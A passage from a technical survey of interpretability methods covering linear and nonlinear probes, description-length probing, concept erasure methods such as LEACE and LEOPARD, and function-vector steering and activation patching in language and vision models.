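When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear probe fails, the network may not have computed the concept at all. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives an example from PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use. An MLP probe for volatility reached its best accuracy at the embedding layer, before the transformer had processed the data. A linear probe improved only after a later feed-forward (MLP) layer. The embedding is a simple projection of the raw numbers, so the MLP probe could undo it and compute the variance itself. The network had therefore not yet computed volatility at the embedding layer, and the large gap between the probes there was not evidence of hidden information.

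A control task would not detect a nonlinear probe that computes the property itself. Control tasks use arbitrary labels to test whether a probe can memorise, but a probe that has learned the formula for variance can be right on new inputs without memorising. A better check is to train the same nonlinear probe on the raw input and measure how much accuracy improves when it is trained on the network's activations instead.

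*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe given only the list of words in the caption scored 0.359. The paper concludes that the relation had been lost at the probed position, not encoded there nonlinearly. An MLP probe on the word list did worse than the linear one.

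Comparing with the raw input can also mislead. Attention can bring two inputs together at one token position without computing anything from them, as probably happened in the first layer of Gray's cellular-automaton network. A nonlinear probe would then fail on the embedding at that position and succeed one layer later, as it also would if the network had stored the information nonlinearly.

### Description length

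Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult it is for a probe to learn a concept. A probe that needs a hundred examples can end up with the same score as one that needs a hundred thousand. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring this difficulty by *minimum description length*, the fewest bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs.

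One way to do this is in batches. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any help, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the batches end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$ and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total cost is

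$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1}, \dots, x_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

A probe that learns slowly scores worse on the early batches, and a probe that only memorises individual examples doesn't improve its score, because it has to predict each label before training on it.

This measure is fairer to simple nonlinear codes than a ban on nonlinear probes. Suppose the two-bit code from earlier is stored on two unknown axes of a 768-number activation, and there are 10,000 labels to send. With a linear probe, each label takes a full bit, so sending them all takes 10,000 bits. But there are only 295,296 squares and pairwise products of coordinates, so naming the right one takes about 18 bits, and the labels then require no more. Arbitrary labels for 10,000 unrelated examples would still take about 10,000 bits. A probe trained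 by gradient descent would need far more than 18 bits to find the product, but it could still save most of the 10,000.

Description length cannot distinguish a stored result from one that the network has not yet computed. The formula for variance is short, so an MLP probe that itself computes volatility from PatchTST's embedding could also have a short description length.

### Simple probes or expressive ones

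Researchers who prefer simple probes argue that a linear probe can do so little by itself that its success is mostly due to the network. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) defends linear probes on this ground and reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. With either kind of probe, accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

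Those who prefer expressive probes, such as Pimentel and colleagues, reply that any probe gives only a lower bound on the information in an activation, so a deliberately weak probe gives a needlessly low bound. Restricting the probe also assumes something about how the network stores information, and we may not know how it stores a concealed goal. The component-shaped probes described earlier are one compromise.

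If a linear probe succeeds, the activation contains the concept in an accessible form. If a wide range of well-trained nonlinear probes fails, that is decent but not conclusive evidence that the concept is absent. But a researcher looking for information that linear probes cannot detect needs the opposite results, a linear probe that fails and a nonlinear probe that succeeds. These results are less informative, because the linear probe may have failed for an ordinary reason and the nonlinear probe may have computed the concept itself rather than found it in the activation.

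## Erasing a concept and measuring what the model still does

When a nonlinear probe detects a concept that a linear probe misses, later layers may or may not use it. Erasure experiments test this more directly. A researcher erases all linearly decodable information about a concept, then tests the model on a task that requires the concept. If the model fails, it was relying on the erased information. If it still succeeds, it must be getting the concept in some other way, possibly from a nonlinear encoding. If the task didn't require the concept, the model could succeed without using it.

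### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted missing words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

The part-of-speech experiment used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats on what is left. This can take dozens of rounds. *LEACE* repeated the experiment and found that 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common tag. After an edit that large, it is hard to tell whether a drop in performance comes from losing part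 of speech or from losing nearly half of the activation's dimensions.

### The LEACE edit

By the equal-means theorem, a linear eraser only has to give every class the same mean activation. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that does this with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The edit has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and multiply by $W$, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. This "whitens" the data, so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
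2. Apply $P$, which keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies in directions correlated with the concept labels. For $k$ classes there are at most $k-1$ such directions.
3. Undo the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtract the result from the original activation.

For a concept with two classes the formula becomes simpler. Let $d$ be the difference between the class means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which we assume has an inverse. Then

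$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

The numerator is proportional to the output of the best least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE therefore moves each activation parallel to the line between the two class means, by an amount that depends on that output.

LEACE can change the activation much less than deleting the direction $d$ does. Suppose the concept $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, $n$ is unrelated content with variance 9, and the activation has two coordinates, $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The class means differ only in the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero removes the concept, but the average squared change is 10, of which 9 comes from removing $n$. The best probe is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly, so LEACE subtracts only $z$ from $x_1$. This leaves $n$ in both coordinates, with an average squared change of 1.

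LEACE also removes fewer dimensions from real activations. It erased part of speech, which had 18 tags, from BERT's activations by removing 17 dimensions instead of 360. On the Bias in Bios biographies, it reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers for gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Probe accuracy and causal effect peak at different layers

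Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and ran the remaining layers as usual. When they used LEACE, word prediction changed only mildly up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6, but that may be because INLP also removed hundreds of other dimensions.

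The paper suggests that part of speech has its causal effect mainly at layer 11. Another possible explanation for the result is that a model has more chance to repair an early edit. After an erasure at layer 3, nine layers remain that could recover a word's part of speech from the surrounding words, compared with only one after an erasure at layer 11. A small effect at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using the information there.

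### Erasing at every layer

*Concept scrubbing* makes such repairs harder by applying LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers produce, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might not fit when used together. Belrose and colleagues therefore worked through the layers in order, fitting each eraser to the activations produced after all earlier layers had been edited. INLP could not be used this way because its damage accumulates until the model produces gibberish.

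They scrubbed part of speech from the input to every transformer block of several language models. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million or so to test the models, and an automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. As a control, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits it takes to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor based only on how often each token occurs.

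| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE at every layer | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

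These models depend heavily on information that a linear probe for part of speech can detect. For LLaMA 7B, scrubbing this information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

It is less certain how much of the increase comes from losing part of speech itself. Three of the Pythia models did worse than the frequency predictor. A model that had lost only its grammatical categories could still predict from token frequencies, so the edits must have disrupted something else in these models as well. LEACE also removes anything else that correlates linearly with part of speech, probably including some of the word's meaning. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only that method.

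After scrubbing, LLaMA 7B kept about half of its advantage over the frequency predictor. Some of that remaining advantage surely doesn't require part of speech, such as predicting a name that has already appeared. But LEACE only equalises the class means, so each block could also have read part of speech nonlinearly from its edited input. We can't tell from the total loss how much each explanation accounts for. Training an MLP probe on the scrubbed activations would help, as would measuring the loss separately on words whose choice depends mainly on grammar.

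### What survives a linear erasure

A nonlinear probe can still recover a concept after a linear erasure. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) studied word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before any erasure, every classifier they tried, including a linear one, could predict gender from the vectors with over 99% accuracy. After a linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier still could. They take this as evidence that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly.

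A simpler explanation is that gender may lie mainly along an ordinary direction, and the remaining differences are side effects. Two classes in natural data almost always differ in more than their means. If the vectors of female-biased words vary more along some direction than those of male-biased words, a linear eraser aligns the two averages but leaves the difference in spread, which a nonlinear classifier can detect. The result also concerns what a classifier can decode, not what a network uses, because no later layers take these word vectors as input.

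He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that after LEACE a concept can even remain linearly readable within groups. Let $w$ be the label of the model's main task (0 or 1) and $z$ the erased concept. Suppose the concept made no difference to the mean activation within either task group, so that the two groups had means $m_0$ and $m_1$ whatever the value of $z$. The mean activation for each value of the concept would then be

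$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid z] = m_0 + \pi_z\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\pi_z$ is the share of inputs with concept value $z$ that have task label 1. LEACE makes this mean the same for both values of $z$. If the task and the concept are correlated, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ differ, so the means can match only if $m_0 = m_1$, and then a linear probe cannot read the task either. So if LEACE leaves the task linearly readable, the concept must remain linearly readable in at least one of the task groups. A later layer could use it through a few ReLU units that are active only for inputs in that group.

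They found leakage within groups in all four vision models they tested on photographs of celebrities. They also ran a test on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A researcher who didn't compare patients within each diagnosis might have missed this leakage, because a probe given only the erased outputs predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did.

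### An erased quantity that returns one step later

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* that an erased quantity became linearly readable again almost immediately. They studied AION-1, a 12-block transformer that takes a galaxy's brightness in several colour bands and an image of it. A small network uses AION-1's output to predict the galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance. They erased spatial extent, which is how much of the galaxy's light lies outside a small central aperture.

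The redshift predictions depend on spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the predictions' $R^2$ fell from 0.931 to 0.556, most sharply for the most extended galaxies. No single component accounted for this dependence. One attention head in the first block encoded spatial extent best, with a probe $R^2$ of 0.767, but removing it changed the redshift score by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. A probe on the other eleven heads recovered spatial extent just as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.771.

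They then applied LEACE to the output of the first block, averaged over token positions. The linear probe's $R^2$ for spatial extent fell from 0.903 to 0, but it was back up to 0.909 immediately after the attention part of the second block, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

The recovered version of spatial extent did not fully replace the original. The erasure lowered the $R^2$ of a linear probe for redshift at the end of the encoder by 0.054, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. So later layers had been using information that the erasure removed, even though the probe for spatial extent recovered almost completely.

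### Residue, copies and recomputation

A concept can survive erasure in several ways, only one of which involves a nonlinear encoding. For example, a model may still predict "are" in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" after a researcher erases grammatical number at the position of the blank, halfway through the model's layers.

The model may be using a *nonlinear residue*, meaning that the edited activations have the same mean for singular and plural subjects but still differ in some other way that the next layer can use. If so, an MLP probe would find the grammatical number at the blank immediately after the edit, before any further layer runs.

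The model may also have *copies at other positions*. The activation at "keys" still holds the plural in linear form, and the next attention layer copies it to the blank again. Linear probes at the other positions would detect these copies, and erasing grammatical number at every position at once should prevent the copying.

The third possibility is *recomputation*. No copy of the number remains, but a later layer works it out again from information that correlates with it, such as which word the subject is. Concept scrubbing counters this by erasing the linear form each time it reappears.

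An MLP probe cannot reliably distinguish recomputation from a nonlinear residue, because the probe may itself recompute the concept, as with volatility in PatchTST. The same check helps here, which is to apply the eraser to the input embeddings and test whether the MLP probe does equally well on them.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers that keep using visual cues after their removal, adds that a cue may have already changed the class scores before it is erased. For example, if an earlier layer raised the score for "boat" because it detected water, erasing the water cue afterwards may not lower that score.

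In AION-1, surviving copies of the information seem the most likely explanation to begin with. LEACE made spatial extent unreadable from the average over positions, but an average can lose information that individual positions still carry. Attention weights positions unequally, so it could bring that information back into the average without computing anything new. Erasing spatial extent separately at every position and repeating the probe would test this. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model recomputes spatial extent.

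### Erasers that also resist nonlinear probes

A stronger eraser might also remove the nonlinear information that a linear eraser leaves behind. One approach uses *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two activations are by implicitly comparing much longer lists of features, such as all the squares and products of the coordinates. Ravfogel and colleagues removed a concept linearly from such a list, then trained a network to turn the result back into an ordinary activation. They tested this on the same gendered word vectors.

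The erasure worked mainly against classifiers that used the same kernel with the same settings. When the kernel was polynomial, such a classifier fell to 59% on average, but a polynomial classifier with different settings still scored 98%. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the researchers had used for the erasure. Part of the problem is converting the edited list of features back into an activation. The features depend on one another, since the square of a coordinate has to match the coordinate, so there may be no activation that has exactly the edited features. The network can then only produce an activation that approximates them.

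Later methods try to make the full distributions of the classes match. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a subspace in which the classes are indistinguishable and discards everything outside it. It measures the difference between two classes with a Gaussian kernel, for which the difference is zero only if their distributions are identical. The number of dimensions to keep is up to the researcher. The version that applies LEACE first works better, because LEOPARD by itself struggles to remove strong linear signals. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT's activations for Bias in Bios:

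| | Nonlinear probe for gender | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations, 768 dimensions | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing accuracy on gender to near chance lowered accuracy on professions by 26 points. Some loss is unavoidable because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions, so an activation that contains no information about gender cannot fully identify the profession. The loss was smaller on a set of tweets in which the writers' dialect, labelled as race, was balanced across sentiments. Accuracy on race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, still seven points above chance, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.

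The method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* works in rounds. Each round trains a network to make the activations less dependent on the concept, then rearranges the result so that other information is easier to preserve in the next round. On BERT, it reduced the best of its nonlinear test classifiers to chance accuracy, while the strongest earlier methods remained 8 to 14 points above chance. Erasing gender also reduced accuracy on professions, by an amount that depended on the model. For activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, with profession labels available during erasure, gender classification could be reduced to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss with BERT therefore partly reflects how BERT mixes gender with profession, not only how the two correlate in the world. The conditional autoencoder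 of *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* has since improved on Obliviator's trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving other information, without using profession labels. Its guarantee assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, which is not true of gender and profession in these biographies.

These methods were built to protect privacy or fairness, and most are hard to use for testing what a model's later layers do. Obliviator produces a new set of features that the original model's next layer cannot use. LEOPARD's output stays in the original space, but a BERT layer that receives only 50 of its 768 dimensions would probably fail whichever concept was erased. The autoencoder is the most promising because its decoder can rebuild an activation with a different value of the concept, and a researcher could then let the model continue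 from there. The concepts studied have mostly been gender and race, although *MANCE* (2026) applies nonlinear erasure to sycophancy and to safety labels on chatbot responses.

### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure experiment can fail in two ways. If the edit leaves some of the concept behind, the model may keep working for that reason. If the edit damages other information, the model may break even though it never used the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and *selectivity* is how little it changes everything else. (This is a different quantity from the selectivity of a probe on a control task.)

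They estimate both with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edits. Let $\hat{P}$ be a validation probe's prediction for the concept after the edit, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For an edit that is meant to switch the concept to another value,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

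where $P^*$ puts all its probability on the new value. For an edit that is meant to remove a concept with $k$ values, $P^*$ is the uniform distribution, and a factor of $k/(k-1)$ multiplies the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the rescaled distance between a probe's predictions for some other concept before and after the edit. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either of them is low.

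The experiment used BERT and sentences from Wikipedia such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must prefer "locks" to "lock". It did so 98.6% of the time. The target concept was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). Canby and colleagues made the two independent in the validation probes' training data, so that a probe for one would not learn to rely on the other. They compared INLP and RLACE, which remove a concept linearly, with AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to push the activation to the opposite side, and with three methods that follow the gradient of an MLP probe until it predicts the opposite value. At the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

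| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. At most settings AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

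The removal methods score low on completeness partly because of how the score is defined. Suppose that after an erasure the validation probe answers "singular" with 90% confidence for every sentence. Its answers carry no information about the subject's number, so the erasure has worked, at least as measured by this probe. But the score penalizes distance from an even split, which here is 0.4, so completeness is only $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes do badly here because every subject in a real sentence has a number, so a probe never learns what an activation without that information should look like. They did not test LEACE.

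AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, all three nonlinear methods were more reliable. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers, which would fit the theoretical expectation that a concept needs a linear form only near the output. But the methods ranked in the same order when the validation probes were linear, and a linear probe can register only changes in linearly readable information. The nonlinear methods were therefore also better at changing the linear part of the encoding, so their advantage is not good evidence that BERT encodes number in a form linear probes cannot detect. The nonlinear methods may do better because they adapt the edit to each activation, while AlterRep pushes every activation along the same few directions.

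Switching a concept also gives a clearer test than removing it. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "boy" from singular to plural, the correct verb changes from "locks" to "lock", and the researcher can check whether the model's prediction changes with it. Removing the concept leaves no correct verb to check against. If the model then predicts "lock", the cause may be the missing concept or an activation unlike any it processed in training.

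## Patching and steering where decoders fail

Two studies, one on language models and one on a vision transformer, found that changing an activation can change a model's output even at a layer where decoders recover little of the answer. Both results could mean that later layers use information that linear probes cannot detect, but neither study compared a well-trained linear probe with a nonlinear one. Also, in both studies, the activations may not yet contain the answer, only the information that later layers use to compute it.

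### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, such as a few countries followed by their capitals. A *function vector* summarises the effect of those examples as one direction in activation space. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), Nadaf computed function vectors by running a model on 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without, and subtracting the average activations at the last token:

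$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{examples}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no examples}]$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation for a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task. In the base Llama-3.1-8B model, this raised accuracy on capitals from 8% to 67%, averaged over eight prompt phrasings, and to 88% with the best phrasing.

Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the answer was missing from the model's intermediate layers, and used three decoders to look for it. The *logit lens* applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an earlier activation:

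$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

The *logit lens* shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The *tuned lens* first adjusts the activation to resemble one from the last layer. Nadaf's version could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates. The last decoder was an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units, trained to predict the answer and tested on unseen inputs. A decoder succeeded if, at some layer, its top ten guesses included the right token for at least 10% of inputs.

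Across 12 tasks and 6 models, the logit lens could read the answer in 61 of the 72 combinations. The tuned lens added one more, the MLP probe another five, and no decoder succeeded in the remaining five. Steering worked in ten of the eleven combinations that the logit lens missed:

| Task and model | Steering, best phrasing | Logit lens | MLP probe | MLP probe, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
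| Capital, Llama base | 88% | 6% | 40% | 13% |
| Category, Llama base | 40% | 2% | 44% | 18% |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 96% | 5% | 49% | 31% |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 100% | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| Capital, Mistral instruct | 54% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| First letter, Llama base | 46% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| Colour, Llama base | 48% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| Colour, Gemma instruct | 90% | 6% | 88% | 93% |
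| Colour, Mistral instruct | 88% | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 44% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

When only the MLP probe could read the answer, Nadaf interprets the encoding as nonlinear, but did not train a linear probe for the answer. The "linear decoders" that failed in the five earlier cases were the two lenses. A lens reads an activation only along the directions that the model uses to output tokens, whereas a linear probe learns its own directions and might have read all five answers. The tuned lens's failures are also less informative because it was restricted to treating each coordinate separately, so a rotation of the activations would be enough to make it fail.

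The last column of the table shows results from a control task with randomly reassigned answers. Nadaf counted a probe as successful only if it beat this control by at least five percentage points. Without the control, the probe would have appeared to read object colours in all six models. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that always lists all of them in its top ten is nearly always right.

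The control prevented false positives, but the colour test was still uninformative. Scores were so close to the ceiling that even a probe that decoded the colour would have little room to beat the control. For Gemma's base model, the logit lens had the right colour in its top ten for 73% of objects, but the MLP probe failed the control. Three of the five combinations that no decoder could read are colour tasks, and scoring only the top guess would test them properly.

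The MLP probe also did badly on answers that the logit lens could read, scoring between 0% and 8% on plurals and past tenses, while the lens scored between 63% and 100%. This is probably because each plural belongs to one word, so the probe was never trained to output the tokens it needed for new words. It did best on categories and first letters, where the same answers recur. Some of its successes rest on little data. The test set for capitals was a fifth of 90 countries, so the gap between 40% and 13% for Llama's base model is about five countries.

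Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between steering and the lenses. The lens scores counted only the next token, while the steering scores accepted an answer anywhere in the first few generated tokens. For first letters, the lens scores also counted only the letter's token without a leading space, but a model continuing a sentence often outputs the version with a space.

The main lens results also come from runs without steering. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction, so a low score there means the unsteered model was not about to answer correctly. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of Mistral's instruct model, the lens's score for object colours rose from 1% to 92%. On capitals, the score for Llama's base model stayed below 8% even with steering, which may be another effect of counting only the next token.

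A function vector is the difference between two class means, so by the equal-means theorem a linear probe can at least partly distinguish prompts with worked examples from prompts without them. The vector therefore carries linearly readable information, most likely an instruction such as "name the capital", which later layers use to work out an answer.

Steering can work best at earlier layers than those where a decoder can read the answer. For capitals in Llama's instruct model, steering worked best at around layer 5 on average, while the logit lens could not read the answer until layer 30. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) describes a similar order in multimodal models. Steering was most effective at earlier layers than those where probes were most accurate, and the answer could be read as a vocabulary token only at still later layers. In one model, however, steering peaked late.

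To show that the function-vector result is evidence for a nonlinear channel, a researcher would have to train linear and MLP probes on steered runs, using tasks with recurring answers and scoring only the top guess. If only the MLP probe succeeded, the researcher would then have to check that the probe was not itself computing the answer from the word in the prompt.

### The counting network

The counting vision transformer comes closer to the evidence we need because Huang and Chang trained linear probes on it. They also patched it at every layer. In the early layers, copying the extra object's patches into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying empty patches over that object in the two-object image changed it from 2 to 1. In the middle layers, copying the patches of the object that appeared in both images could change the answer in either direction. Patching the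 class token worked only in the final layers. Information about the extra object therefore seems to spread to other patches before it reaches the class token.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, each object's patches hold only a weak trace of the total count, and attention reads these traces while it is still writing the count into the class token. A rival explanation is that each object's patches already store the exact count in a nonlinear form that the probes miss.

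Experiments with more objects suggest that patches hold partial contributions that add up, rather than a stored total. If a patch stored the exact count, we might expect copying an object from a four-object image into a one-object image to produce the answer 4. Copying the rectangle produced 2, and only at layers 6 to 8, counting from 0. Copying one of the squares as well produced 3 at layers 6 and 7. No combination of the rectangle and two squares produced 4. These results aren't conclusive, because the class token might average a patch that holds 4 with unedited patches that hold 1, which would also produce intermediate answers.

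The probes also had a harder task than the network. Each probe had to use a single patch to pick one of ten counts, while the class token can combine many patches. Suppose that each of 16 patches holds the count plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rounding the value in one patch gives the right count 38% of the time, but rounding the average of all 16 gives it 95% of the time. A probe on one patch would therefore do poorly even though every patch stores the count linearly.

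Several simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Because the images are synthetic, a researcher could generate many thousands more and retrain the probes. A linear probe on the average of all the patches would test whether the network combines weak linear traces. If linear probes still did poorly while an MLP probe decoded the exact count from one patch, nonlinear storage would be the better explanation.

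### Decodable but not used

The opposite result, information that a linear probe reads but later layers ignore, is easier to establish. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert a number $N$ to base $B$ and report the digit at position $D$, which is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. At the token for $D$, a linear probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, as it might if the network computed the formula step by step, but the output positions took $D$ from that token, not the quotient. Darade and Thorat showed this by replacing what the output positions read from that token with the equivalent from another run. When the two runs differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, no answer changed, although the quotient depends on both. When they differed only in $D$, the output became the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. Much of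 the quotient was linearly decodable even before training, so the probe's high score partly reflects how the architecture mixes its inputs.

A network can use information even when an intervention on that information has no measured effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A linear probe's predictions of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, and deleting the probe's directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues edited the attention queries and keys directly, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes.

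Failed steering is also weak evidence that a model ignores something. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical exam questions. The probe was 71.6% accurate at detecting wrong answers to questions that the model usually gets right, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of steering with fixed directions corrected these errors. Yet erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures had almost no effect. The signal was probably entangled with information that the model needed to answer the questions at all.

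### The limits of patching

If a patch changes the output, later layers use something in the activation, but the change doesn't show what they use. In the counting experiments, adding a second object increases the total dark area as well as the count. A researcher could separate the two by copying activations from an image with the same count but a different area, and from one with the same area but a different count. This is possible because one rectangle covers as many image patches as three squares. Darade and Thorat's experiment is convincing because they varied one quantity at a time in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends controls that patch in unrelated activations, since a large effect from those would mean that the disturbance itself changes the answer.

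Patching only part of an activation moves less unrelated information, but it can break a nonlinear code. Take the earlier two-bit code, in which $b = ac$ stores a concept $c$ next to an unrelated bit $a$. If a researcher copies only $b'$ from another run, the later layers compute

$$a\,b' = a\,a'\,c'$$

which equals the other run's $c'$ only when $a$ and $a'$ match, or half of the time. The average effect is the same as if $b$ carried nothing about $c$. The researcher has to copy both bits together, and would not know to do that without already suspecting the code.

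Interventions can also put a model into states it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues found such departures in practice for several common methods, including edits along a difference between mean activations, the kind of direction that function vectors use. The departure is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can activate a pathway that plays no role in normal operation.

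Copying a complete activation at one token position avoids part of this problem because that activation occurred in a real run. However, its combination with the surrounding activations can still be new. In the counting network, for example, activations for an object's patches in a two-object image are placed among activations from an image with only one object.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect this problem by planting artificial pathways in four language models. The simplest consisted of extra units of the form

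$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$$

where $b$ is slightly larger than $u^\top x$ ever gets on the test prompts. These units stay silent in normal use, but an edit that pushes $x$ past the threshold switches them on, and they can then produce the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how close an edited activation was to its natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Those activations tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations behind genuine successes.

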